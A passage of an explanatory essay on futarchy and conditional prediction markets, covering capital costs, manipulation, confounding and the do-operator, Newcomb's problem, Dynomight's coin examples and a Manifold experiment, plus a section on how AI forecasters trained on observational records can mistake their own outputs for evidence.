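The window should also end when the decision is made. If traders think the board might wait until it knows more, they have to factor in what it might learn, and the prices no longer describe a choice made today. In *Decision Selection Bias* Hanson therefore recommends a short window announced in advance. He would also pay traders more for information just before the window opens, so that they reveal what they know before prices are measured.

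### When a wrong price stays wrong

The less likely a condition is, the less a trader can expect to earn by correcting the conditional price, and the purchase ties up her money until the decision. Suppose she believes that the right price is p, the market price is q, and the condition has probability π. Her expected gain on each called-off contract is π(p − q). If her money could have earned interest at a yearly rate r, and the decision is t years away, the purchase is worthwhile only if

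π(p − q) > r × t × q.

The trader who paid $104.99 to move the price from 50 to 55 cents could expect to make about $5 if 55% was right and the board replaced the chief executive. With a 20% chance of replacement, her expected profit falls to $1. At 4% interest, the same $104.99 would have earned $1.05 in the bank from January to the end of March, so she would have done slightly better to leave it there.

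A much larger error can persist if the option is unlikely to be chosen. Take a company whose chief executive has so many allies on the board that the chance of a replacement is only 1%. The shares have a 50% chance of ending above $100 if the chief executive stays, and the "keep" price is correct at 50 cents. The "replace" price is 40 cents, but a well-informed analyst knows that it should be 60 cents. The market therefore recommends keeping the chief executive when it should recommend a replacement.

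The analyst could buy 100,000 "above if replaced" contracts for $40,000. Even if the price did not rise as she bought, her expected gain would be 0.01 × $0.20 × 100,000 = $200, which is less than the $400 that $40,000 would earn in three months' interest. The trade would be profitable only if the chance of replacement were above 2%, so she doesn't correct the price, and the board gets the wrong advice.

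To avoid the lost interest, Hanson proposes letting people bet with assets that earn a return, such as index fund shares or inflation-indexed government bonds. A joint market would also reduce the lost interest, because the analyst could buy "replace and above" outright for 0.4 cents (1% of 40 cents), so 100,000 contracts would tie up only $400. But she would lose all of it 99% of the time, and she would also be betting that the market had not overestimated the chance of a replacement. Either way, her expected gain is still only $200, which would hardly pay for a day of research into the company.

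Subsidies help only if they are large enough. In *If I Had A Million*, Hanson budgeted $1,000 per firm. In a yes-or-no market with the logarithmic rule, that would allow a b of about 1,440. A trader who correctly moved the price from 50 to 55 cents would then expect to make about $7 if the chief executive were certain to be replaced, and less than $1.50 if the chance of replacement were 20%. Hanson counted on chief executives to supply the rest of the money by trying to manipulate the prices.

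Hanson argues that a market with power over important decisions cannot stay thinly traded. If a little money could change the result, people with a stake on both sides would bet more. If only one side did, speculators would profit by betting against it. A small number of traders need not be a problem in itself. Hanson cites laboratory markets that pooled information well with four people trading $4 over four minutes.

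*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a case where too few people might bet against the manipulator. A consultant asks a blockchain organisation for $1 million for work it doesn't need. The organisation's tokens would be worth 98 cents if the proposal passed and $1 if it failed, and the rule requires the "pass" price to be 2% higher than the "fail" price. The consultant holds the "pass" price at $1.02 by buying every token on offer, overpaying by 4 cents each. If other traders sell 10 million tokens, this costs $400,000 and brings in $1 million. The consultant would lose money only if they sold more than 25 million, and many holders would rather keep their tokens than sell over a small loss in value. If the proposal fails anyway, the exchange cancels the purchases, so the attempt costs little more than the submission fee. Hanson's speculators could stop the consultant,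 but only if they had enough spare money and were confident that the buyer knew nothing they didn't.

An AI forecaster needs no trading partners and ties up no capital. In September 2026 FutureSearch used its system to forecast eight large companies' earnings per share three years later, both if they kept their chief executives and if they replaced them. A run covering all eight cost about $30. The system predicted lower earnings after a replacement in every case, but the differences were small compared with its uncertainty. Forecasting an option with a 1% chance of being chosen costs no more than forecasting a likely one. However, an analyst who knows that a forecast is wrong has no way to profit by correcting it.

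## What follows a choice and what the choice causes

FutureSearch's system predicted lower earnings at all eight companies if they replaced their chief executives. New chief executives may do worse, but boards also tend to replace chief executives when a company is already in trouble, and earnings would then be low afterward even if the replacement helped. A board deciding whether to dismiss someone needs to know which explanation is right, and a conditional forecast doesn't show that.

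### Two readings of "if"

The observational reading of a conditional forecast is the conditional probability P(Y | A), the probability of outcome Y across all worlds where someone chooses option A, for whatever reason. The interventional reading, P(Y | do(A)), is the probability of Y if someone brings A about from outside and everything that A does not cause stays as it was. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who explains do(X = x) in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) as "holding X constant (at x) by deliberate action".

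Suppose an epidemic is on its way and is equally likely to be severe or mild. The government will find out which before it decides whether to lock down. It locks down 90% of the time if the epidemic is severe and 10% of the time if it is mild. In 100 equally likely versions of the future:

| | Futures with a lockdown | Deaths in each | Futures without a lockdown | Deaths in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
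| Severe epidemic | 45 | 70 | 5 | 100 |
| Mild epidemic | 5 | 14 | 45 | 20 |

A lockdown prevents 30% of deaths in either kind of epidemic. The conditional forecasts nevertheless make it look deadly:

E[deaths | lockdown] = (45 × 70 + 5 × 14) / 50 = 64.4

E[deaths | no lockdown] = (5 × 100 + 45 × 20) / 50 = 28

These forecasts are accurate. A trader in a called-off market who priced lockdown deaths at anything other than 64.4 would expect to lose money. But a government that chose the option with the fewest expected deaths would keep everything open.

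To find the effect of a lockdown, we have to impose it on all 100 futures, and then do the same with no lockdown:

E[deaths | do(lockdown)] = 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 14 = 42

E[deaths | do(no lockdown)] = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

The ranking reverses, and a lockdown now saves 18 lives on average. Severity is a confounder because it influences both the government's choice and the number of deaths. The conditional forecast for a lockdown mostly describes severe epidemics, and the forecast for no lockdown mostly describes mild ones.

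The ranking can reverse even if the government is less responsive than this. If it locks down in a share p of severe epidemics and 1 − p of mild ones, the conditional forecasts are 14 + 56p with a lockdown and 100 − 80p without one. The ranking reverses when p is above about 0.63.

### Adjusting for a confounder

Both calculations average the same death tolls and differ only in the weights. With z for severity,

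E[Y | A] = Σ_z E[Y | A, z] P(z | A)

E[Y | do(A)] = Σ_z E[Y | A, z] P(z).

The second line is called the adjustment formula. Pearl (2014) derives it by writing the probability of a whole future as a product of three factors, P(z) × P(A | z) × P(Y | A, z). The middle factor describes how the government chooses. If someone outside the government imposes the option, that factor no longer applies, so Pearl deletes it and sums the product of the other two over all values of z.

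The formula works only for a suitable set of variables. Javidian and Valtorta's *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria* gives the condition, called the "back-door criterion". None of the variables may be an effect of the choice, and together they must block every path between choice and outcome that runs through a cause of the choice. Severity meets this condition, but the number of hospital patients three weeks after the decision does not, because a lockdown works partly by reducing that number. Comparing only futures with equally full hospitals would hide much of the lockdown's benefit.

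Someone also has to know, or assume, what causes what, because probabilities alone are not enough. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that the do-operator is undefined until someone has specified a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The table of 100 futures doesn't show whether severity influences lockdowns or lockdowns influence severity. If lockdowns somehow made epidemics severe, the same table would mean that lockdowns did cause deaths.

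The two readings agree if the outcome does not influence the choice and nothing unknown to the forecasters influences both. In the example, they would agree if the government ignored severity when choosing, for example by tossing a coin. They would also agree if everyone knew the severity when making the forecast. In a severe epidemic, the forecasts would then be 70 deaths with a lockdown and 100 without, on either reading.

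### Where the gap comes from

The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compares conditional markets to observational studies in medicine, which can mislead in the same ways. In one example, a treaty to cut carbon emissions does nothing, but rising emissions frighten voters into demanding it. Emissions will then be higher in the worlds with a treaty, and a market would correctly predict this. This is called reverse causation, because the outcome causes the choice.

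A falling share price may lead a board to dismiss its chief executive. A market can rule out this reverse causation by having traders bet on the price in two years' time, conditional on a dismissal in the next month. A common cause can still distort the forecast. In another of Dynomight's examples, a billionaire who has just bought the company is rumoured to hate the chief executive and want to ruin the firm. A dismissal next month would suggest that the rumour is true, so traders would expect the shares to be worth less after a dismissal, even if the chief executive is terrible.

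It can be hard to tell from a price which of these is going on. In 2022 a play-money market put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and at an implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought the most likely explanation was that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and aggressive leaders might have escalated the war in other ways.

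The decision maker may also know something that forecasters don't. Suppose a training programme for nurses would prevent either 10 deaths or 50, with equal probability. The health ministry commissions a confidential study to find out which, and will adopt the programme only if the answer is 50. A forecaster should then predict that the programme, if adopted, will prevent 50 deaths, although adopting it without the study would prevent 30 on average. The two figures differ because the ministry selects on the size of the effect, even though no outside event influences both the adoption and the number of deaths.

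Dynomight describes a similar problem with a proposal by the blogger Scott Alexander to let a market predict whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read their appeal. Suppose an assistant forwards only appeals with at least an 80% chance of success. Traders who know about the assistant would bid even a terrible appeal up to 80%, since they get their money back unless the assistant thinks it good enough to forward. One reader objected that this strategy loses money if other traders can judge appeals better than the assistant, because they will sell contracts on appeals that will fail. The distortion therefore depends on how much traders know compared with whoever selects the appeals.

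### An election that makes no difference

In 2015 the LessWrong user Anders_H gave an example in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* in which everyone agrees on the facts and the market still gives bad advice. Hillary Clinton is running against Jeb Bush for president, and Kim Jong-Un is threatening a nuclear attack on an American city. A rebel may overthrow Kim first. There are seven equally likely states of the world:

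| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power and attacks | 1 state | 1 state |
| Kim stays in power and does not attack | 1 state | 1 state |
| The rebel overthrows Kim, and there is no attack | 1 state | 2 states |

Within each state, changing the winner would not change whether an attack happens. The probability of an attack is therefore 2/7 whether someone intervenes to make Clinton win or to make Bush win. But the conditional probability is 1/3 given a Clinton victory and 1/4 given a Bush victory, so the market makes Bush look safer.

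Traders could adjust for Kim's fate with separate markets on whether he stays in power and on the risk of an attack under each combination of ruler and president. If Kim stays, the risk is 1/2 under either candidate, and if he falls it is zero, so the formula gives (4/7) × (1/2) = 2/7 for both. Anders_H considered this impractical in general because the number of markets would grow exponentially with the number of confounders, nearly all bets would be refunded, and people might disagree about which confounders to include. A commenter replied that the number of markets need not grow so fast if most variables influence only a few others.

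Another commenter asked why traders would not wait to see whether Kim fell. Anders_H answered that the problem arises when people trade before they learn about the confounder, and the decision comes afterwards. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, describes the same sequence, in which traders set a price and new information appears and then influences the decision. He calls the resulting gap between conditional and causal estimates decision selection bias.

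### Hanson's oval

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates the bias with a company that may dismiss its chief executive. The horizontal axis of his diagram shows the share value if the chief executive is dismissed, and the vertical axis shows the value if the chief executive is kept. Traders know only that the true point lies in an oval, with every point in it equally likely. The board knows the exact point and picks the better option. The price for "dismissed" is therefore an average over the part of the oval where a dismissal is better, and the price for "kept" is an average over the rest. Hanson plots these two prices as an "apparent center", which in his example favours keeping the chief executive even though the true centre of the oval favours a dismissal.

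Two equally likely scenarios are enough to produce the same reversal:

| | Shares if dismissed | Shares if kept | What an informed board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | $100 | $80 | Dismisses |
| Scenario 2 | $110 | $120 | Keeps |
| Average | $105 | $100 | |

On average, dismissal is $5 better. But the board dismisses only in scenario 1 and keeps only in scenario 2, so the market prices are $100 for "dismissed" and $120 for "kept".

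A board that really knows the scenario will choose correctly without these prices. The prices are dangerous for a board that knows no more than the traders, if the traders think it knows more. Such a board would see a $20 advantage for keeping the chief executive and would give up an expected $5 a share by acting on it.

Hanson chose the shape of his oval to make the bias as bad as possible. He then drew many others and concluded that the problem is "rare overall". His ovals show that a board can have much private information without reversing the market's advice, but not how often the advice is wrong in practice, because nobody knows how the possible values of real policies are distributed. Governments respond to how bad a situation is, as in the lockdown example, so it would be unwise to assume that the bias is small.

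Hanson argues that the problem goes away if no information arrives between the price and the decision. Dynomight disputes this, partly with a thought experiment about two coins.

### Futarchy and Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have long argued about whether a rational person should choose by conditional probabilities or by causal ones. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* summarizes the two positions. Under evidential decision theory, a person judges an option by what choosing it would indicate about the outcome, while under causal decision theory they judge it by what they believe it would cause. In the notation used here, a person following the evidential theory chooses the option with the highest E[Y | A], and one following the causal theory chooses the option with the highest E[Y | do(A)].

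The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. Called-off bets reward traders for estimating E[Y | A], the expected outcome given that an option is chosen, and the decision rule then picks the option with the highest estimate.

Newcomb's problem shows where this matters. Suppose a city governed by futarchy may take either a closed box alone or the closed box together with a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the city would take only that box. Otherwise it left the closed box empty. The city's expected winnings are:

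E[winnings | closed box only] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

E[winnings | both boxes] = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Traders would set these prices even if they believed in causal decision theory, because a bet on "both boxes" counts only if the city takes both, and the closed box is then almost always empty. A city that follows the market would therefore leave the $1,000 behind. A causal decision theorist would object that the city can no longer affect what is in the closed box. If the probability that it is full is q, taking only that box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more.

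Evidential theorists think the market is right, and can point out that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem tend to end up far richer. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, grants this but argues that the success does not generalize to other problems. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's decisions from doing well because of one's opportunities. One could say that people who take one box get rich because the predictor offers them a full box. Wells also constructs a problem in which, he argues, a fair comparison of winnings counts against evidential decision theory.

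The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that the evidential theory recommends "managing the news", or acting to get good signs rather than good results. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that the theory has this flaw. They disagree that Newcomb's problem proves it, because some rival theories also recommend taking only the closed box. Kment thinks that Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory but that cases devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed support the evidential one.

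But an evidential theorist does not have to accept the market's advice against a lockdown. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, discusses a standard example in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. A naive evidential theorist would avoid smoking because it is a sign of the gene. In the "tickle defence", which Vassend credits to Ellery Eells, the gene causes smoking by producing an urge that people can feel. Anyone who has noticed the urge already has evidence of the gene, and smoking adds nothing to that evidence.

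The same goes for a government that has seen its own epidemic data. Once it knows that the epidemic is severe, its choice is no further evidence about severity, and the evidential theory recommends a lockdown, with 70 deaths expected rather than 100. The market forecasts 64.4 deaths with a lockdown and 28 without one, but using those forecasts applies the evidential theory to what the traders know, which is less than what the government knows. In Newcomb's problem, however, nothing the city knows about itself removes the correlation between its choice and the prediction.

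Vassend doubts that this kind of repair always works. He argues that the evidential theory cannot account for cases where the best action has no influence on the desired outcome.

### AI models trained on records of choices

Suppose an AI model learns from records of many epidemics like those in the table, but the records leave out severity. If someone asks how many people will die "if the government locks down", the most accurate answer is 64.4, and a proper scoring rule would reward the model for giving it. More records of the same kind would only confirm the figure. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that a system which learns to repeat whatever has coincided with good results ends up following evidential decision theory.

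A model can do better if both the records and the question mention severity. Language models also learn from textbooks, medical trials and people's explanations of their decisions, so they may have learned that governments lock down because an epidemic is severe. But a model that has learned this can still give the observational answer, which is the correct answer to the question as asked.

Another problem arises when a model's input includes its own output. Language models are sequence models, which repeatedly predict the next item from everything that came before. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model is trained on the actions of an expert who has been told where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the training data doesn't include what the expert was told.

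As a prediction of the expert's results, P(prize | opens box 1) = 1 is correct, and so is the same figure for box 2. Now the model has to choose for itself. It picks box 1 at random, reads its own choice as if the expert had made it, and concludes that the prize must be in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2. Treating the choice as an intervention gives the right answer:

P(prize | do(opens box 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

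Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a delusion. They conclude that a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. The correction again depends on the causal graph. If someone put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the choice really would guarantee a prize.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs the guess "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew the answer. The model may therefore treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and base later output on the mistake.

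They also describe a related failure, in which a model expects its own later actions to be as bad as those of the people it learned from. Players choose a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond, because most of them later choose a heart. A model trained on these games and asked for a winning player's first move will therefore give a heart two-thirds of the time, although a player who can stick to diamonds should start with one. Policy forecasts could go wrong in the same way. If most cities abandon a three-stage programme halfway, a forecast conditional on starting it will show poor results, even for a city that intends to finish.

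Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results fixes both problems in the limit. In the card game, the probability that the model starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Such retraining is easy in a card game, but a government can't run hundreds of epidemics to produce the training data.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that current models still give a lot of weight to text in their own transcripts. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) took unfinished reasoning from a model that was choosing moves on a grid and added a sentence asserting that the move it ranked second was correct. When the model had given its first-ranked move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the second. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Neutral sentences of a similar form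 had much less effect. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models working as agents often repeat a command they have just seen fail, even when the feedback is perfect.

Neither experiment isolates the mistake in the box example. The added sentence explicitly claimed that a particular move was right, and the repeated commands may be copying, since language models are more likely to produce a sentence that already appears in the preceding text. But both results are a reason for caution when a model writes out a scenario before giving a forecast. If it happens to write that the government locked down, it may then describe a severe epidemic, because lockdowns usually happen during severe epidemics.

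### Asking for the effect

*Causal Inference*, a set of course notes from February 2026, separates three kinds of question: "What if I see?", "What if I do?" and "What if I had done?" In ordinary English, "if the government locks down" can mean either of the first two, so the person asking has to make the difference explicit. In the lockdown example, correct answers would be:

| Question | Expected deaths |
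|---|---|
| If the government decides to lock down, how many people will die? | 64.4 |
| Suppose a lottery unconnected with the epidemic orders a lockdown. How many people will die? | 42 |
| The epidemic is severe. If the government locks down, how many people will die? | 70 |
| The government locked down and 70 people died. How many would have died without a lockdown? | 100 |

The last answer is 100 because 70 deaths under a lockdown reveal that the epidemic was severe.

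A lockdown ordered by lottery is not a sign of anything, but people might ignore it, and more of them would then die. The question would be better if it specified that people comply as they would with any other lockdown. It should also include the date of the lockdown and specify that the severity of the epidemic, and everything else before that date, stays as it was.

Careful wording can specify what a forecaster should estimate, but the forecaster still needs causal knowledge to estimate it. Careful wording also makes the forecast harder to check. The death toll after an ordinary lockdown is enough to resolve the first question in the table, but the lottery question can't be resolved unless the government holds a lottery. Without a lottery, any called-off bet on that question would end in a refund.

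The government can instead ask five ordinary factual questions whose answers are the inputs to the adjustment formula. It would ask how likely the epidemic is to be severe, and how many people will die with and without a lockdown if it is severe and if it is not. It can then calculate the 42 and the 60 itself. It has to define "severe" by something measurable before the decision, such as the share of infected people who needed hospital treatment by 5 January.

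The result will still be wrong if the government has overlooked another confounder. For example, the government may also be more likely to lock down when hospitals are short of nurses, and a shortage of nurses causes deaths whatever the government does. It could ask the oracle what else is likely to influence both its decision and the number of deaths, which is a factual question too.

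## Whether letting the market decide removes the bias

Adjusting for confounders one at a time is laborious, and a decision maker can miss one. Hanson proposes to deal with them all at once by letting the market decide. In *Decision Selection Bias* he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the market prices lack. If the market decides at a time everyone knows in advance, the decision should not use any such information.

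### Why a binding price might be enough

Take the company whose rule is to replace its chief executive if the "replace" price closes above the "keep" price. One second before the close, "replace" stands at 55 cents and "keep" at 40. Traders can see both prices, so they already know what the board will do, and the replacement tells them nothing new. A hostile new owner or a secret report could influence the decision only by moving the prices first. In symbols, with p for the closing prices and A for the option they select,

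P(Y | A, p) = P(Y | do(A), p).

The equation applies only to the winning option. At these prices the board never keeps the chief executive, so the probability of an outcome conditional on keeping them is undefined.

A board that treats prices as advice can get some of the same protection. Hanson says he raised the problem in an October 1999 talk, and in a 2006 paper he recommended letting people with access to the decision maker's information trade. A director who knew about merger talks would then trade on that knowledge, which would move the prices. Hanson also recommended that the decision maker announce the timing of the decision just before making it.

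This reasoning applies to the moment the market closes. Most traders buy earlier, and in June 2025 Dynomight published an objection about what they would be willing to pay before the close.

### A coin that someone will scan

Suppose a buyer thinks a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents to the buyer. Now the seller adds a condition. After the sale, a laser will scan the coin and a computer will simulate millions of flips. If more than half come up heads, the bet goes ahead. Otherwise, the buyer gets a refund.

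Dynomight points out that the contract is now worth at least 50 cents, because the bet goes ahead only on a coin that favours heads. Say the buyer thinks the coin's true chance of heads, b, is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. The scan cancels the bet on the 20% coin. Someone who pays q therefore expects to gain

0.5 × (0.60 − q),

which is zero at 60 cents. Dynomight's own formula, E[max(b, 0.5)], gives 55 cents, but that is the average amount that comes back to someone who pays 50. The break-even price is E[b | b > 0.5].

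Dynomight then replaces the scanner with a market. Other people bid on similar contracts, and the flip goes ahead if the price settles above 50 cents. If these bidders know anything about the coin, the price will settle above 50 cents more often when the coin favours heads. The market works like a poor scanner, so the buyer should still offer more than 40 cents, though Dynomight expects the extra amount to be less than 10 cents.

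### The worse coin costs more

Inflated prices do harm mainly when some options' prices rise more than others, and Dynomight's second example shows that this can happen. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When trading ends, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels all bets on the other.

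Without more information, coin A is the better one to flip. But suppose a trader buys a contract on coin B at 90 cents and expects others to find out what kind of coin B is before the market closes.

| Coin B | Chance | Closing price of B | Result for the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 59% | $1 | The organiser flips B, and the trader gains 10 cents |
| Always tails | 41% | 0 | The organiser flips A, and the trader gets 90 cents back |

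The trader can't lose, and the same is true at any price below $1. Real markets make mistakes, so Hanson allows for a share α of cases in which the organiser flips the wrong coin, whichever kind B is. The break-even price of B is then

0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

With a 10% error rate, that comes to 93 cents. B stays more expensive than A as long as the error rate is below about 49%, so traders need only believe that the market does slightly better than chance.

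### A theorem about payment formulas

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts would make traders always bid what they believe. In the theorem, a trader pays x for a contract, the market closes at price y, and the outcome is z. The payout can be any function f(x, y, z), except that the trader gets x back whenever y is below some threshold c.

To see why no formula works, take two traders who disagree about a coin only in the cases where the market calls off the bet:

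| | Chance the bet goes ahead | Heads if it goes ahead | Heads if it doesn't | Heads overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 50% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Second trader | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |

Suppose they also agree on the probability of every combination of closing price and outcome when the bet goes ahead. Then they expect the same payment under any formula, because they both get a refund in the cases they disagree about. So they will pay the same price for the contract, rather than 40 cents for one and 55 for the other.

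Dynomight's original proof assumed only that the two traders expect the same average outcome when the bet goes ahead. A reader noticed that this assumption is too weak. Two traders can both expect 600 hospital patients on average but disagree about the spread, so they would expect different payouts from a formula that squares the number of patients. Dynomight replaced the assumption with the stronger one used here, that the traders agree on the whole joint distribution of price and outcome. The conclusion still holds because the proof only needs one such pair of beliefs to exist.

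The theorem requires some chance, at the time of the trade, that the market will call off the bet, so it doesn't apply to a trader who knows the closing price. It also assumes that a low price always rules the option out. Finally, it concerns the price of a single option, whereas futarchy only has to rank the best option first. One commenter made this last point, noting that a second market pays out in exactly the cases where the first one calls off its bets. Dynomight replied with the two-coin example, in which the ranking is also wrong.

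### The experiment on Manifold

Bolton Bailey turned the two-coin example into a real market on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money. Everyone knew the odds for both coins and knew that Bailey would reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closed. *Experiments with Futarchy*, an article from the site's newsletter, reports that traders quickly bid coin B up to about 90%. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to close the gap, but it remained.

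Dynomight had predicted this, concluded that futarchy does not work in general, and argued that anyone who thinks it does should state the extra assumptions that prevent such a result. But Dynomight also acknowledged that the closing prices, set after the reveal, did reflect causes. Only someone who acted on the prices before the reveal would have been misled. A rule based on closing prices would have picked the right coin, flipping B when B always lands heads and A otherwise. Its overall chance of heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 83.6%, which is better than always flipping A.

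To get a wrong decision as well, Dynomight proposed a version with no fixed closing date. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading at once, a 2 reveals coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The close is therefore as likely to come before the reveal as after it. If it comes first while B is the more expensive coin, the organiser flips B without anyone knowing what it is. The break-even price of B is the chance that the organiser flips B and it lands heads, divided by the chance that the organiser flips B at all:

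0.59 / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5) = 0.74.

So B trades at 74 cents against 60 for A, and half the time the worse coin is flipped. The loss is only one percentage point here, but it could be much larger, because by the same calculation B would trade above A as long as its chance of always landing heads was above about 43%.

The newsletter agrees that the original example is flawed but compares it to gerrymandering. A party with 40% of the vote can win six of ten districts if someone draws the boundaries carefully, yet few people conclude from this that republics cannot work. The newsletter lists three features of the experiment as artificial: the odds are known exactly, one option's secret comes out before the market closes, and the market price determines which coin is flipped. Exact odds make the mistake easy to see, but the calculation works just as well with rough ones. News about one option is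 not unusual, since a government choosing between an established vaccine and a new one may have trial results for the new one on the way. The third feature is part of futarchy, which proposes letting prices settle the choice.

Manifold's users also tried a more playful test, a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, Tumbles locked in a move, and traders then bet on whether they would win the match if they played rock, paper or scissors. They played the move with the highest price. The traders won 4–3, but random moves would win such a match half the time, and the newsletter also says it wasn't a meaningful test.

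### Price, information, decision

Hanson accepts that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after the prices are set but before the decision is made. In Bailey's market this information comes at the scheduled reveal, and in the version with no fixed date it may come on any day until the market closes. Hanson thinks practical uses of futarchy can avoid this sequence.

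For a decision maker who does not know when the time will be right, he suggests opening a market just before each possible decision date, with waiting as an additional option. On the day before coin B's nature comes out, the three prices would be:

| Option | Fair price |
|---|---|
| Flip coin A today | 60 cents |
| Flip coin B today | 59 cents |
| Wait | 83.6 cents |

A bet on "flip B today" goes ahead only if the organiser flips B today, before anybody can learn more, so the prospect of a reveal no longer inflates its price. The price of the bet on waiting includes the value of the reveal instead, so the organiser, who follows the market's prices, waits.

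This remedy has drawbacks. If the market chooses to wait on most days, the exchange refunds nearly all bets on acting today, so traders earn little by pricing them correctly. To price bets on waiting, traders must also forecast how well later markets will choose.

A clear decision moment also interferes with the usual protection against manipulation, which is to average prices over several days. Suppose Bailey had used the average price over the final week, and B had traded at 90 cents for six days, then fallen to zero on the seventh when it was revealed to be the tails coin. Its average would have been 77 cents, and the rule would have required flipping a coin that everybody knew would land tails. Traders who anticipated this would stop bidding at about 70 cents, the highest price B could hold for those six days and still lose on its weekly average if it proved to be the tails coin, but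 that is still well above 59. A shorter window reduces the problem but makes it cheaper to hold a price up until the close.

Scott Alexander suggested a different remedy in *Mantic Monday* in January 2026. His example is a market on economic growth under a Democratic or Republican president. In it, there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election, which would help the economy and raise the Republican's chance of winning from 50% to 90%.

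| | If the Democrat wins | If the Republican wins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth without oil | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Growth with oil | 10% | 7% | 3 points |
| Conditional forecast today | 5.31% | 3.88% | 1.44 points |
| Forecast of the conditional price on election eve | 6.25% | 3.25% | 3 points |

The Democrat's policies are worth 3 points whether or not there is oil, but today's conditional markets show less than half of that. Alexander would open a second pair of markets, in which people bet on what the first pair's prices will be on the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil. Both prices will exist whoever wins, so the exchange never has to cancel these bets, and the difference between the second pair's prices is the full 3 points.

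In Bailey's market, the same method would have given the right price for coin B. Between the reveal and the close, B would have a 59% chance of trading at $1 and a 41% chance of trading at zero, so a forecast of that price is 59 cents. The method would not help in the version with no fixed date, because the last price before the close may already be inflated. Alexander also points out that some information may not reach the market by election eve. If many voters are doing well but the statistics do not yet show it, they may vote Republican, and growth will later turn out to be high for reasons unrelated to the winner.

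### When a trader's own bid decides

The trader who pays 90 cents for coin B relies on other people to push its price down if it turns out to be the tails coin. Several commenters on Dynomight's post argued that this reasoning fails when the trader's own purchase could give the option the highest price.

One of them imagined someone who accidentally bids the price of the bent coin up from 40 cents to 51, five minutes before the close, while still believing it has a 40% chance of heads. That person knows their own bid pushed the price above 50, so they should sell rather than conclude that somebody has good news about the coin. More generally, whoever moves an option into first place has to believe it deserves to be there, because their trade causes the bet to go ahead.

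The same commenter gave a medical example. Suppose doctors use a market to choose a cancer treatment, and amputating the left leg is the best treatment only if tests give a result that has a 1% chance of occurring. People can safely buy the amputation contract at a high price, because they will get a refund unless the tests favour amputation. But they would start selling if amputation looked likely to win before the test results arrived. On this view, the prices of unlikely options can be far too high while the leading option is still the best one.

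Dynomight agreed that a trader who knows they are the last to bid has a reason to bid honestly, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second, so earlier prices would mean little.

The version with no fixed closing date shows how far the commenters' argument reaches. Suppose coin B is at 59 cents and a trader considers buying one contract at 61, which would put B ahead of A. Half the time trading ends before the reveal, and the purchase loses 2 cents on average. The other half of the time the reveal comes first. The trader then gains 39 cents if B is the heads coin and gets a refund if it isn't. The expected gain is

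0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.5 × 0.59 × 0.39 = 0.105,

or about 10 cents. A trader who knows that B is the worse coin should still push it into the lead. The commenters are right about the last five minutes of a market with no news on the way, and wrong if news may still arrive and the market may close without it. That is also where Hanson draws the line.

### The bronze bull and the bailout

In the coin examples, the information comes from outside the market. Another critic of futarchy argues that traders themselves would create a confounder, even if they were all rational and the market decided everything.

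Suppose somebody proposes a bronze bull for Times Square, ten times taller than the one on Wall Street, as a monument to prosperity. It would cost half a billion dollars and slightly reduce national welfare. Traders may think that a market would approve such a waste only if it expected good times. A bet on welfare given approval is then mostly a bet on a strong economy, and its price will be high. With welfare at 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, both equally likely, let the bull cost 2 points either way, and let the market approve it in 60% of good times and 40% of bad times:

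| | Approve the bull | Reject the bull |
|---|---|---|
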